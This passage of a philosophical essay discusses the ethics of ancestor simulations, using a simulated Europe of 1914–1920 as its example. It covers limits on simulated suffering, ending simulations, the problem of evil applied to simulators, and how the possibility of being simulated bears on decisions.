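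Metzinger proposes four necessary conditions for suffering, which give some idea of how a simulator could comply. The being must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself so that it can experience a state as its own, and have some states that feel bad. It must also be unable to notice that its experience is only a representation, because a being that noticed this could detach itself from the pain. He argues that if engineers block any one of these conditions, the being can't suffer.

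Taking away consciousness would turn the conscripts into shadow-people, and taking away all bad feelings would remove the fear and grief that drove events. Blocking either of the other conditions looks more promising to a historian. A conscript with shrapnel in his leg would still register the damage, guard the leg and shout for a stretcher, but would not experience the pain as happening to him. Agarwal and Edelman, whom Metzinger quotes, think a system might keep the benefits of pain this way, though it would need more computing power.

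A simulated soldier who could not suffer would probably not fight the war as the original did, because real soldiers cowered, prayed and ran out of fear for themselves. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) raises doubts that anything could fulfil the function of pain without suffering. If those doubts are justified, the simulator has to choose between obeying a rule against causing suffering and simulating the soldiers accurately. Metzinger calls his four conditions for suffering only a first working concept, so a simulator who relied on them might cause the suffering they believed they had prevented.

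A less demanding rule could set a minimum for each life as a whole, so that nobody had a life not worth living. In the earlier example of 100 people, the simulator would have to improve the lives of the ten at −50. It could do this for the conscript who dies at Verdun at twenty by simulating his childhood too, or by having the shell miss him. But simulating his childhood would mean starting in the 1890s, and having the shell miss would change the history.

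The rule would also require some way of measuring how well lives go, and estimates differ widely. Metzinger assumes that almost all conscious human beings are built to have more suffering than joy over their lives, and he thinks cognitive biases and self-deception largely prevent us from seeing this. On this view, a minimum of zero would rule out simulating both the war and the Europe of 1913, and probably any accurate simulation of ordinary human life. Someone who thinks most lives go well would allow 1913 and many of the lives of 1916.

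### A way out, and a committee

Simulated people could also have a right to leave. The baker could move to a peaceful simulation while a shadow-person took his place in the trench. He can't ask to move if he doesn't know he is simulated, but the simulator could treat some of his actions as requests, such as deserting, shooting himself in the foot or praying to be elsewhere, as soldiers in the real war did. However, a man who prays to go home wants to return to his wife in Lyon, so the simulator would have to move her too, and then the people she would miss. If it honoured every such request, shadow-people would soon make up most of the front.

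Bradley and Saad show how a simulator could make the right to leave worthless. When the company tells Emma what she is, she says she would like to leave its research centre. Security measures stop her, and eventually she rarely tries to escape. Because the engineers can reshape her goals, we can infer little about whether she is content from the fact that she stays. A law that let conscripts leave would therefore also have to forbid the simulator to edit their wish to do so.

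Independent review would restrict who may run a simulation of the war without changing the events in it. A committee applying the rules for animal experiments would ask the historian of the French mutinies whether a formula for morale, or a program trained on soldiers' letters, could answer her question instead. It would reject the tour company at once, because entertainment does not produce important knowledge. If it took the requirement of humane treatment seriously, it would also have to reject the historian, because soldiers who were treated humanely in the simulation would not mutiny.

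Much would depend on who sat on the committee. *How to deal with risks of AI suffering* discusses leaving such decisions to informed, open-minded people who have no conflicts of interest and can argue freely, but objects that the beings most affected can't take part. That is a serious problem when those beings are a new kind of machine whose experience nobody on the committee can imagine. It matters less here, because the committee would be deciding about human minds and could read the letters the original people wrote home. Metzinger's story about the European guidelines is a better reason for caution, since companies that sold simulations would want seats too.

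### Ending a simulation

Ending a simulation of Europe from 1914 to 1920 would also end the lives of more than 400 million simulated people. Jenkins expects simulators to end historical simulations at about the point where the people inside could build their own, to avoid simulations within simulations. Bostrom similarly says that if simulating a posthuman civilization takes too much computing power, we should expect our own simulation to end when we are about to become posthuman. Both predictions concern what would be convenient for simulators and leave open whether ending a simulation would be wrong.

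On a common account, which Bradley and Saad mention, death is bad because it deprives people of the good life they would otherwise have had. Ending a simulation could therefore harm the people in it even if the end were instant and unexpected, although the view in Banks's novel that such an end harms nobody has some appeal, since nobody would be left to mourn. A simulated widow of thirty in 1920 might have had forty more years, and the simulator could have made them peaceful. Bradley and Saad add that a digital person might lose more than an ordinary human being, because she could have lived indefinitely.

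They also reject the defence that the company deletes copies of Emma to protect the public, because the company created the danger by creating her. They think the company's best defence is that, given how it treats her, she is better off not existing. Someone running an ancestor simulation might likewise claim that a man switched off during a bombardment is better off not existing, but whoever runs the simulation is also responsible for the bombardment.

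At this scale, the computation needed to continue a simulation is a weak reason for switching it off. Giving Europe's 450 million people another 50 years each would take about 7 × 10^31 to 7 × 10^34 operations, which a planetary computer could finish in less than a ten-millionth of a second. If the computer were needed for something else, the simulator could store everyone's state and resume later. Storage would take about 5 × 10^23 bits, assuming very roughly 10^14 synapses per brain and ten bits per synapse. But storing people indefinitely would be no better for them than deleting them, so a rule against switching simulations off would have to set a date for switching them back on.

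A rule that no simulation may ever end would be hard to keep. The survivors would have children with the same claim to go on living, and their descendants would eventually build large computers. A more practical rule would require the simulator to let everyone alive in 1920 live out a long life in peace, and to find their children a place in its own civilization. By then the simulator would have the history it wanted and would no longer need to deceive anybody, so it could tell them the truth.

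The simulator could also borrow Turchin's idea of storing each person's mind at death, and wake the war's dead in 1920. Bostrom mentions an afterlife as a real possibility for simulated people. A two-year-old who died of influenza could grow up, and the simulator could wait to wake her until her parents were there to look after her. The war would be just as bad for the people who died in it and those who mourned them, but the dead would not also lose the rest of their lives. Of all the limits, a peaceful life afterwards would interfere least with a historian's work, because it would change nothing before 1920. For the same reason, it would not prevent any of the suffering she set out to simulate.

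A government that banned ancestor simulations would still have to decide whether to end the ones it found. Suppose inspectors discover an illegal simulation of Europe that has reached July 1916. If they switch it off, they kill everyone in it, and if they leave it running, the Battle of the Somme continues. To avoid both, they would have to pause it, stop the war, and explain to 450 million people what had happened to them. The government would need to plan for those people before it began enforcing the ban.

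## What the suffering in our own world would say about its simulators

If we live in a simulation, whoever runs it has respected none of these limits. Nobody paused our history in July 1916 or asked the men on the Somme for their consent. Some philosophers infer that we are probably not simulated, because people capable of simulating us would not have allowed so much suffering. Others think the suffering is better evidence of what any simulators would be like than of whether they exist.

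### Reasoning from suffering to no simulation

The problem of evil is the question of why an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God would permit suffering. Facal (2024) applies it to simulators in *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*. Bostrom pointed out that simulators would have something like God's power and knowledge over their simulation, so if they made our world, they must lack goodness, since they permit its suffering. Facal thinks people able to run such simulations would very probably be good, and concludes that we are probably not simulated.

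Facal argues that only a highly cooperative species could build the necessary computers. He thinks malevolent beings could not cooperate for long, so a cooperative species must evolve some concern for its partners, which it tends to extend to outsiders. He finds the same tendency in human history. The share of people who die in war has fallen, states have abolished slavery and judicial torture, women have won the vote, and animals have gained some rights. A civilization much older than ours would presumably care about simulated people too.

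Cooperation doesn't guarantee kindness to outsiders, though. The armies on the Somme depended on millions of people cooperating with their own side to kill the other. Facal allows for such setbacks and claims only a long-term trend, but his evidence for it comes almost entirely from one species, mostly over the last few centuries. If we are simulated, the simulators made the history in which slavery ended, and we may not be able to learn anything about their own history from it. His evidence therefore depends on the assumption that our history is not a simulator's invention, which is part of what is in dispute.

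Facal considers whether a lone malevolent person could have made our world against the wishes of a kind civilization, and replies that one person would probably lack the resources to simulate a whole universe. But earlier in the paper he accepts that simulators could leave out whatever nobody is looking at, and by Bostrom's estimate one person with a planetary computer could easily run such a simulation.

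Simulators might also be good people who had to let us suffer, for example to learn how to prevent a pandemic in their own world. Facal answers that they could have simulated us without feelings, and that each such explanation makes the simulation hypothesis less likely by adding a detail to it. Any one explanation is less likely than the bare claim that we are simulated, but the explanations are alternatives, so their probabilities add up. Besides the lone sadist, they include ruthless researchers, companies that do not believe their characters feel anything, and simulations that run too fast for anyone to have stopped them yet.

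Facal does not estimate how far our suffering lowers the probability that we live in a simulation. If we start with Chalmers's 25%, or odds of one to three, and assume that only one simulation in 100 would contain suffering like ours, the odds fall to one to 300, a probability of about 0.3%.

### The selection reply

In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019) discuss the view that future AIs will be benevolent and therefore never simulate the past. They reply that if benevolent AIs refuse, the simulations that do exist are run by AIs that are not benevolent. They write that this might lower the probability that we are simulated, but perhaps only from 99.999% to 99.9%.

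These figures come from simple counts. Suppose that if nobody abstained, there would be 99,999 simulated histories like ours for each unsimulated one. The probability of being in a simulated history is 99,999/100,000, or 99.999%. Now suppose that 99% of simulators abstain on moral grounds, and that all simulators would otherwise have run the same number of simulations. About 1,000 simulated histories remain, and the probability is 1,000/1,001, still about 99.9%.

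Although 99 out of every 100 potential simulators are kind, every one who goes ahead is indifferent to suffering or worse. The people in a simulated war could not infer from the kindness of most civilizations that their own simulator was kind. (The exception would be a kind simulator who switched off intense pain, as Turchin proposes.)

The reply and the calculation based on Facal's argument both discount 99% of simulators, but according to one we are almost certainly simulated, and according to the other we almost certainly are not. This is partly because one starts from odds of 99,999 to one that we are simulated, and the other from odds of one to three. The rest of the difference depends on what benevolent civilizations do instead of simulating wars.

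Suppose there is a 25% chance that potential simulators are as numerous as in the example, and a 75% chance that there are none. If the kind ones run no simulations, every history that exists contains suffering like ours, so our suffering is no evidence about whether we are simulated, and the probability that we are stays just under 25%. If they run happy worlds instead, only 1,001 of the 100,000 histories contain suffering like ours. Our suffering would then be unlikely if simulations were common but expected if there were none, so the probability that we are simulated falls to about 0.3%. Facal's inference is therefore strong only if kind civilizations create many happy people, and only if we count those people among the ones we might have been.

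The selection reply also has weaknesses. It works only if the number of simulations is enormous before anyone abstains. If there were only 99 simulated histories for each unsimulated one, abstention by 99% of simulators would leave about one, and the probability that we are simulated would be 50%. The reply also assumes that the unkind 1% exist. If moral progress is universal, nobody runs such simulations and we are not in one. Someone who gives universal moral progress a 90% chance, and otherwise accepts the figures, should put the probability that we are simulated at about 10%.

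Turchin and colleagues count aliens among the possible simulators, which makes universal abstention harder to believe. An alien civilization that wondered why it saw no others might simulate many possible civilizations, including ours, to estimate how common they are. Our descendants' kindness would then not be enough to prevent such simulations. Facal's argument covers aliens, since he applies it to any cooperative species, but it has to hold for practically all of them.

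An indifferent simulator also has no reason to make simulated people conscious if consciousness takes extra computing and does nothing useful. Most simulated people might then not be conscious, and our being conscious would suggest that we are not simulated. Turchin and colleagues mention this objection but add that consciousness may simply accompany the computation.

They also suggest, tentatively, that a mind's weight in such calculations may be proportional to the energy its computation uses, because otherwise anyone could multiply the number of minds by slicing a computer into thinner layers. If a simulated mind uses a millionth of the energy of a living brain, the 1,000 remaining histories together weigh only a thousandth as much as the unsimulated one, and the probability that we are simulated drops to about 0.1%. The billion simulations in their own example would still outweigh the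 real history.

Richard Carrier argues on his blog, richardcarrier.info, that even an evil designer, or one indifferent to our welfare, should have shaped the world to suit its aims. Since we see no sign of that, he says, people who believe in a simulation have to invent bizarre aims to fit what we observe. This is a fair objection to the idea that our simulators want a spectacle, and Turchin and colleagues remark that most people's lives are probably too boring to make an interesting game. But a historian who wants an accurate past has an ordinary aim, and would make a world that looks exactly like one nobody designed. If we are simulated, our simulators are more likely to resemble the historian of the French mutinies than a sadist.

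### Plagues as a simulator's crime

Believers in God have had to explain the same suffering for much longer. In 1918 some people saw the influenza as divine punishment. The University of Liverpool's *If our reality is a video game, does that solve the problem* (2020) recounts that the Bishop of Zamora, in Spain, resisted the authorities' calls to close his churches and held extra masses and processions. It also quotes the philosopher Galen Strawson, who thinks the world's suffering proves that no all-powerful, all-knowing and wholly benevolent God exists.

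The reply that God gives people free will works better for the war than for the influenza, because people chose to shell one another but did not choose the virus. Philosophers distinguish moral evil, which is suffering that results from wrongdoing, from natural evil, which is suffering from causes such as disease and earthquakes.

Dainton (2018) suggests in *Natural Evil* that the influenza might be a moral evil after all. If simulators designed our world, they chose the settings that produce plagues and earthquakes, as the designers of a video game choose how violent it is. On this view, God created the unsimulated level, which contains far less natural evil, and gives the people there, like us, the freedom to do wrong.

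Believers who doubt that a computer could be conscious can still accept this. Dainton points out that simulators might feed a virtual world to biological brains through implants, or build an artificial planet and hide this from its inhabitants. Believers would not have to give up their scriptures either, since the simulators may have copied real history in most respects. He finds a precedent in Basilides, a second-century Gnostic, who taught that lesser deities had made a descending series of 365 heavens and that ours was the lowest.

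On this account, though, our world is not a faithful ancestor simulation. If the unsimulated level has so little natural evil, its history presumably included no pandemic that killed tens of millions. Our simulators would then have added the influenza themselves, and would have less excuse than someone who only repeated what had happened. Bostrom's argument also gives the account less support, since people curious about their own past have no obvious reason to put plagues into it.

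Dainton thinks that belief in God nevertheless makes the simulation argument much stronger. Someone who is certain that God exists and knows of no better explanation for natural evil should conclude that we are almost certainly simulated, even if she would otherwise expect posthumans to run few simulations.

The philosopher of religion David Kyle Johnson had previously used similar reasoning against theists who say they need not explain natural evil because they already know that God exists. In *Natural Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis* (2011), he argues that this position commits them to the "very unpalatable" view that God did not design our universe and that we probably live in a simulation.

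The difficulty for believers, as Johnson (2012), in *The Simulation Hypothesis and the problem of natural evil, part III*, presents it, is that three claims seem incompatible:

1. God exists, and is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good.
2. God designed the physical universe and its laws.
3. Natural disasters, and the suffering they cause, result from the laws of our universe.

Johnson compares the believer to a man who knows, through an infallible psychic connection, that his neighbour Caleb could never do anything monstrous, but who then sees overwhelming evidence that Caleb has murdered a baby. The man should conclude that somebody else did it, not that murdering babies is acceptable. Likewise, Johnson argues, a believer who is certain of God's goodness should conclude that somebody else designed our universe, most likely a computer programmer. All three claims can then be true,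 because God designed the physical universe that contains the computer, and the laws that cause our earthquakes belong to the program.

In support, Johnson puts the chance that we are simulated at about 20%. He lists five possible futures, one of which has us creating simulated worlds, and treats all five as equally likely. A reader objected that splitting one of those futures into several would change the estimate. The objection is sound, but Johnson needs only the weaker claim that a programmer is a more likely designer than, for example, Descartes's evil demon.

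Religious writers have more often blamed natural evil on demons, or on the Fall, humanity's turning away from God. Crummett (2020), in *The real advantages of the simulation solution to the problem of natural evil*, compares these explanations with Dainton's. Dainton rejects the demon explanation because science explains earthquakes and diseases. Crummett replies that in the best version of the theory, which he attributes to the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, demons corrupted the natural order long ago and need not cause each earthquake, so the theory does not contradict geology.

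He thinks the demon theory faces a different problem. The laws of nature are apparently very finely tuned for life, and an inconclusive struggle between angels and demons would be unlikely to produce such laws. He imagines two people fighting over a radio with twelve dials of a hundred settings each, on which only about five combinations pick up a station. There are 10^24 combinations, so the fight would almost certainly end in static. Simulators, by contrast, would have chosen the laws they wanted. Many believers also reject the kind of demons the theory needs.

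The Fall does not easily explain animal suffering, because animals suffered for hundreds of millions of years before there were humans to sin. William Dembski, a Christian writer, suggests that God foresaw human sin and put the suffering into the world in advance, partly to show how serious sin is. Crummett objects that much of this punishment falls on babies and animals, and that people would learn the wrong lesson from it, since those who learn about prehistoric suffering naturally conclude that humans did not cause it. The simulation solution fits the fossil record, and it is easy to see how a badly designed world would hurt the people in it. Crummett takes no position on whether the solution is right overall.

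The main objection is that God could have stopped the simulators. One of Johnson's readers compared God to a parent, who should give children only as much freedom as they can handle. In reply to a similar objection, Dainton argues that the laws of our world already permit technologies that cause enormous suffering, and that most simulated people may have lives well worth living. Johnson doubts that free will excuses God even for ordinary moral evil, and says that theists have no answer to why God would let a programmer create such a world. His doubt seems justified, because if free will does not excuse the programmer who arms a simulated gunner, it is hard to see why it would excuse God for letting simulators release a virus on a planet.

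Facal argues that Dainton, Crummett and Johnson have the problem backwards, because we know that suffering exists but not that simulators do. He and Dainton agree that no good being designed this world. Facal concludes that probably nobody designed it. The believer Dainton describes is already certain of God, and so concludes that a less good being designed it. Natural evil gives people without that certainty no reason to believe in simulators.

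### How large and well run our simulation would be

All these arguments assume that our world contains the suffering we believe it does. In *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, Schwitzgebel (2024) doubts that we could rely on this if we were simulated. He puts the probability that we are simulated at 0.1% to 1%. But if we are, he thinks there is a substantial chance, perhaps 10%, 50% or even 90%, that the simulation is small or brief enough to make many of our ordinary beliefs false. It might contain a single city, whose inhabitants vanish when they leave and reappear with false memories of their travels. Or it might have begun on 1 April 2024, the date of his paper, with fossils and old buildings already in place.

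Chalmers thinks a large simulation would be simpler than a small one, because the simulators could set a few laws of nature and let it run. To simulate only one city, they would have to invent news from elsewhere and keep everyone's false memories consistent. Schwitzgebel replies that a planet contains far more people and objects than a city, and that simulators who noticed an inconsistency could repair it and rewrite people's memories. Chalmers accepts that simulators might leave out the distant stars to save computing power. Schwitzgebel says that, by the same reasoning, they might leave out everything beyond the city.

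Chalmers argues that most simulated people would live in large simulations. Schwitzgebel answers that tiny ones might be extremely common, since people today rarely simulate billions of individuals, and climate models treat populations as totals. But the number of simulations matters less than how much computing they use. Nearly all of that computing would go to simulating brains, so if simulators used a tenth of it for tiny simulations, those would hold about a tenth of all simulated experience, however many there were. Nobody knows the real proportion.

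How much history a simulation covers affects how much suffering we can blame its simulators for. If our world is a simulation that began in 2024, nobody in it died at the Battle of the Somme. Its simulators would be to blame for the suffering since then, and for making us grieve for people who never existed.

Schwitzgebel then supposes that our simulation is large and stable after all, so that the wars and plagues really happened in it. Either the simulators could not prevent them or they preferred not to. He finds it hard to believe that they were unable to, since they could have saved millions of people by giving Hitler a heart attack, which would not have seemed miraculous. An even smaller change would have been enough in October 1918, when gas temporarily blinded Hitler near Ypres and a slightly heavier dose could have killed him.

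Schwitzgebel thinks it is more likely that they preferred not to. They might be adolescents who enjoy our little guns and uniforms, scientists who see us as laboratory animals, or artists who think the Holocaust is essential to their work. He asks what kind of ethics review board would approve such an experiment.

Leibniz defended God by arguing that this is the best of all possible worlds, and the philosopher Eleonore Stump by arguing that each person suffers only what gives them the best chance to flourish. Schwitzgebel follows David Hume in replying that someone already certain of a good creator might reasonably accept such claims, but that nobody would reach them by looking at the world. Simulators are even harder to defend this way, because nobody claims to know in advance that they are good.

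Schwitzgebel thinks a world with such simulators is worse than one where the same suffering comes from the indifferent forces of nature, just as a child's death from murder or neglect is worse than one from an unforeseeable accident. He and Garza argue that simulators would have a god's obligations to us. Schwitzgebel therefore hopes that our world rests on "a large, stable rock" instead.

If we are simulated, the suffering in our world probably comes from neglect. A malicious simulator could have put us in something like the virtual hells of Iain M. Banks's novel *Surface Detail* (2010), which Dainton discusses, where billions of conscious people suffer continually. A kind simulator could easily have made our world better. Its mixture of good and bad best fits an indifferent simulator, or one of the reckless ones Crummett imagines, who did not realize that we would be conscious. Simulators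 could at least revive the dead afterwards, but if the kind ones abstain from running such simulations, those who remain are the least likely to do so.

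## How common simulations would change what we ought to do

Bostrom thinks being simulated would change little about how we should live, because ordinary scientific study of the world would still be our best guide to what the simulators had made. But he and several other writers have also found reasons to act differently if simulations are common, and not all of them favour kindness.

### A selfish reason to be kind

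Suppose that the historian of the French mutinies can run her simulation and no law forbids it. Bostrom suggests that she still has a reason to worry about how she treats the people in it. Her own world may be a simulation, in which case its simulators could reward or punish her for her conduct, perhaps in an afterlife. Those simulators can't be sure that nobody is simulating them, so they have the same reason to behave well. Even people in an unsimulated world have this reason, because they can't be sure that their world is unsimulated. The more everyone acts on this reason, the likelier it becomes that simulators will reward good conduct, which strengthens the reason further. Bostrom calls the result "a kind of universal ethical imperative", which everyone would have an interest in obeying.

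The argument assumes that nobody can rule out being simulated, that simulators may reward or punish people, and that they are more likely to reward kindness than cruelty. The last assumption is the weakest. Simulators who don't care what we do are not the main problem, because they make the reason smaller without reversing it. The trouble comes from simulators who would prefer us to be cruel. Say the historian thinks there is a 20% chance that she is simulated. If she is, she thinks there is a 2% chance that running the war would cost her a thousand-year afterlife, and a 1% chance that refusing would cost her the same, because her simulators had been looking forward to watching. Running the war then costs her an average of

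0.2 × (0.02 − 0.01) × 1,000 = 2 years

If we swap the 2% and the 1%, she instead loses two years by refusing. With stakes this large, the answer depends on which of two tiny probabilities is bigger, and she has little idea how to estimate either.

Her one piece of evidence about her simulators is the war in her own past. If she is simulated, they let it happen, so any fear they had of their own simulators did not restrain them. They seem unlikely to punish her for doing as they did, though people do sometimes punish others for crimes they have committed themselves. Simulators who took the imperative seriously would probably not have created a world with that war in it, so she is unlikely to be judged by any who did.

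### Playing to an audience

Hanson (2001), in *How To Live In A Simulation*, bases much less kind advice on the same uncertainty. He assumes people have ordinary wants, such as living longer, avoiding pain and being well thought of, and asks how someone who might be simulated could best satisfy them. He guesses at the simulators' motives from the simulations people make now, and suspects that the vast majority of historical simulations will be made for entertainment.

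His example is a simulated party at the turn of the millennium, made so that one visitor from the future can attend. If the visitor leaves, the simulator may erase the other guests and create new people for the street outside. A guest who understood this would try to keep the visitor amused. He would have little reason to save for retirement or help the poor in Ethiopia, because he will never retire and his world contains no Ethiopia.

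Nobody knows whether they are at such a party, but Hanson thinks the various possibilities tend to favour the same conduct. He says we should care less about others, live more for today, take part in important events, and keep the famous people around us interested. He also thinks we should be entertaining, which can mean being funny, violent or heroic. He recommends living a praiseworthy life in case the simulators like to play God, though he doubts such people would put much emphasis on humility.

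He adds that anyone who notices an especially interesting event might try to keep it from ending, since the simulation might end soon afterwards. In a simulation of Europe from 1914 to 1920, that event would be the First World War. A German general who accepted this argument in October 1918 would have had a selfish reason to oppose the armistice.

In a mailing-list exchange with Hanson, Hal Finney counted 21 "if"s in Hanson's essay and objected that such reasoning depends heavily on what the simulators want. In *Innocence Lost*, Dainton (2002) doubts that anyone could follow all of Hanson's advice at once, and suspects that trying would make a person obnoxious enough to hasten their end.

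The most harmful part of Hanson's advice is to care less about others, and his argument for it is weak. He argues that distant people may be fakes run by very simple programs. But if there is a 20% chance that we are simulated, and half of all simulations leave out the people a charity would help, a donation has a 10% chance of helping nobody and keeps 90% of its expected value. A charity that was worth supporting before is almost certainly still worth supporting.

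Dainton worries more about the powerful. Someone who leads an especially interesting life has more reason than most to think it is simulated, since future people might want to share the experience. He remarks that this realization might not have a wholly beneficial effect on political leaders. A prime minister who suspected that he alone was real might find it easier to send other men to the front.

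### What our own choice would tell us

Bostrom thinks that if we ever ran ancestor simulations, we would have to conclude that we are simulated too, because running them would be strong evidence against his other two alternatives. It is also tempting to think that if we refused to re-create the war, we could perhaps conclude that nobody had created ours.

Preston Greene describes such a decision in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*. A computer scientist, Margaret, has written a program that will run millions of variations of her own past life. To prevent simulations within simulations, the program ends any in which the simulated Margaret decides to run it. Margaret would love to see the results, but if she is simulated, running the program will kill her.

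Greene assigns a value of 1 to running the program as the original Margaret, −1 to running it as a simulated one, and 0 to not running it. Evidential decision theory judges an act by what we should expect to be true if we learned that we had chosen it. Suppose there are a million simulated Margarets, who all reason as the original does. If she learns that she has chosen to run the program, she should think it a million to one that she is simulated. The expected value of running it is then

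(1 / 1,000,001) × 1 + (1,000,000 / 1,000,001) × (−1) ≈ −0.999998

so she should not.

Causal decision theory counts only what an act would bring about. Running the program can't make Margaret simulated, so her choice depends on how likely she thinks it is that she already is. She should run the program if she thinks she probably isn't simulated, and otherwise she shouldn't. But her answer depends on what she expects to decide. The more confident she is that she will run it, the more reason she has to think that she is simulated and that running it will kill her. As she turns against running it, the danger seems to disappear, which gives her a reason to run it after all. By the reasoning of the philosophers Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce, the theory recommends neither option in such a case. Greene agrees with those who find running the program plainly irrational.

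If Margaret refuses, she can also infer that she is probably not simulated, as long as her reasons would have moved the original Margaret too. Humanity could infer much less from refusing to simulate the war, because Margaret has to consider only one original, whose decision matches hers, while we would have to consider every civilization able to simulate people like us. Suppose, as before, that one civilization in ten becomes posthuman and that those running ancestor simulations run a million each. If one posthuman civilization in 10,000 runs them, about 91% of people are simulated. If only one in ten million does, about 1% are. Our refusal is almost equally likely in both cases, at 99.99% and 99.99999%, so it is almost no evidence about which case we are in. It would be good evidence only against the view that most civilizations run such simulations.

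Dainton argues that even if humanity went extinct, we could still be living in a simulation, because aliens might be running it. He thinks the BBC's radio coverage of the 1936 Berlin Olympics was probably the first broadcast that listeners around other stars could have picked up. Advanced aliens might learn enough from later signals to simulate human lives, and their historians might run many simulations of our last years to find out how we could have survived.

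He also describes simulations that a ban on ancestor simulations might not cover, because they need no conscious computers. Future people might use brain implants or drugs to spend a day believing that they were living in 2002. If each person did this once, and there were 10,000 generations of ten billion people, there would be 10^14 such days. People lived about 2 × 10^12 real days in 2002, so the simulated days would outnumber them by about fifty to one. Such a trip is morally very different from re-creating the war, though, because anyone who suffered in a private hallucination would have chosen to enter it and would wake up afterwards.

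Dainton also doubts that moral scruples will stop our descendants from running ancestor simulations. Most people are glad to have existed, and he asks whether it might even be immoral not to create such people. He takes more seriously the objection that simulators deceive the people they simulate, but says simulators might decide that existence is worth the deception.

Evidential and causal decision theory both let us learn from a choice once we have made it, so we could take the same comfort from refusing to run ancestor simulations under either theory. That comfort is a small reason to refuse under evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory it is no reason at all, because nothing we decide now can change whether a simulator caused the Battle of the Somme.

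We might instead promise to run only kind simulations. If we meant worlds without wars, the promise could not be evidence that we live in one, because we remember wars. At most, it could be weak evidence that nobody would have simulated a history like ours. A more hopeful promise would be to simulate the war and then give everyone in it, including the dead, a long and peaceful life. If our choice is evidence of what simulators tend to do, this would be some evidence that our own simulators plan the same for us. An evidential decision theorist would therefore have a reason to simulate the war, because doing so would give us grounds to hope for an afterlife. But 450 million new people would have to live through the war. Under causal decision theory we would gain nothing, because our simulators' plans do not depend on ours.

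### Relief now or a better far future

A nurse in Paris in 1919 might have to choose between caring for influenza patients and working for the new League of Nations in the hope of preventing another war. If her world is a simulation that stops in 1920, the League will never prevent a war, but any patients she cared for will still have had water and clean sheets.

Some altruists think the far future will contain so many minds that the direct effects of our actions on those alive now hardly matter. In *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, Tomasik (2016) replies that if most copies of us live in short simulations, all of them help somebody when we relieve suffering now, while work on the far future does good only for the copies who have one. By a copy he means anything whose decisions mirror ours exactly, so that when we choose to help, it does too.

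His calculation compares the two kinds of work. He measures experience in years, with simpler minds counting for less, and uses five quantities:

- E is the amount of experience on Earth over the next century or two.
- N is the amount of experience in all the computing that an average civilization does in its far future.
- F is the fraction of that experience that belongs to detailed simulations of planets like ours, shortly before their inhabitants spread into space.
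- T is how much more it matters to influence a year of experience in the far future, where feelings may be more intense and easier to control.
- D is a discount for the difficulty of influencing the far future at all.

If civilizations simulate planets like ours in proportion to how many there are, there are N × F / E simulated planets for each real one. Let S be the value of helping now and L the value of working on the far future. Helping now does good on the real planet and on all the simulated ones, while work on the far future does good only on the real one:

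S = E × (1 + N × F / E) = E + N × F

L = N × T × D

L / S = (T × D) / (E / N + F)

Tomasik sets D at 0.001. This is the product of a tenth, for the difficulty of telling whether an act will help or harm the far future, and a hundredth, for the chance that later generations or their machines will undo our work. He sets T at 10,000, guessing that 0.01% of far-future experience will be 100 million times as intense as ours. He sets F at one in a million, supposing that a ten-thousandth of far-future experience belongs to ancestor simulations of some sort and that 1% of those cover a period like ours. E / N is probably below 10^-30, so it barely affects the result. The far future is still 10,000 × 0.001 / 0.000001, or 10 million, times as important as the present. Without any simulations, the same figures would make it 10^31 times as important.

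| Assumptions | L / S |
|---|---|
| No simulations of planets like ours (F = 0) | 10^31 |
| Tomasik's figures | 10^7 |
| All far-future experience is in such simulations (F = 1) | 10 |
| T = 1, D = one in ten million, F = one in a million | 0.1 |

As the third row shows, no number of simulations could make helping now the better choice if Tomasik is right about T and D. Their product is 10 and F can't exceed 1, so work on the far future is at least ten times as valuable. Helping now is better only if we have far less influence over the future than he supposes, as in the last row. The estimate of that influence is the weakest part of the calculation, and it doesn't depend on simulations.

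Tomasik stresses that his numbers are rough, and he favours a mixture of both kinds of work, along with more research on the question. He worries that some ways of reducing suffering might free computing power for more simulations, and he considers this an important objection. He is especially concerned about wild animals, and one of his examples of short-term help is replacing lawns with gravel so that fewer insects live and suffer there. If we are simulated, having fewer animals would reduce the computing power our world needs, and the simulators might use the difference to run more worlds full of suffering animals. This objection applies much more to preventing lives than to nursing someone who is already alive.

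Another objection is that many copies of an experience may matter no more than one. Tomasik thinks this is wrong. He adds that most simulations would differ in small details, though this answers the objection only if near-copies count separately. He thinks even a 1% or 0.01% chance that we are simulated is enough to make a large difference, because if simulations do exist, an enormous number of copies may be doing good at once.

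Trying to ban ancestor simulations is far-future work in Tomasik's sense. If our world is a simulation that ends before anyone here can build an ancestor simulation, a campaign for a ban will protect nobody, but a hospital that opens this year will still help its patients.

### The danger of being switched off

Jenkins thinks it highly probable that we live in a historical simulation. He expects it to end when the technology for making such simulations becomes widely available, which he estimates will happen around 2050, and concludes that planning beyond that date is futile.

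His main reason is the load that nested simulations would put on the computer at the unsimulated level. In a passage that Tomasik quotes, he cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that all the particles in the universe could store at most 10^92 bits. If every simulated civilization ran a million simulations, there would be 10^96 of them after sixteen generations, or 10,000 for every bit. But a simulated computer can do only as much work as the simulators allow. They could limit the resources at each level, or let a crowded simulation run more slowly, which the people inside would not notice. Simulators who wanted to use the computer for something else might still prefer to end the simulation.

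The simulators might also be especially interested in the period when Jenkins expects them to stop. Robert Bradbury, whose estimate of a planetary computer's power appears in Bostrom's paper, suggested in an exchange with Hanson that the purpose of a simulation might be to see how civilizations cope with runaway technological change, and under what conditions they choose to give up dangerous technologies. Such an experiment would have to continue well into the stage when civilizations start running their own simulations.

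Even if Jenkins were right about the simulators, planning would not be futile. Suppose there is a one in three chance that we are simulated, and that half of all simulations like ours end around 2050. A plan whose benefits come after that date would then keep five-sixths of its expected value. If we were 90% sure that our world would end around then, the plan would keep a tenth of its value, and some plans, such as vaccine research, might still be worth carrying out.

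Hanson remarked in March 2001 that anyone who hopes for rich descendants should also hope to be living in a simulation. Bostrom replied that simulators would probably often end simulations that came to need a lot of computing power, so it would be best for us if almost nobody ran simulations. That would also spare the people who would otherwise have to live through a simulated war.

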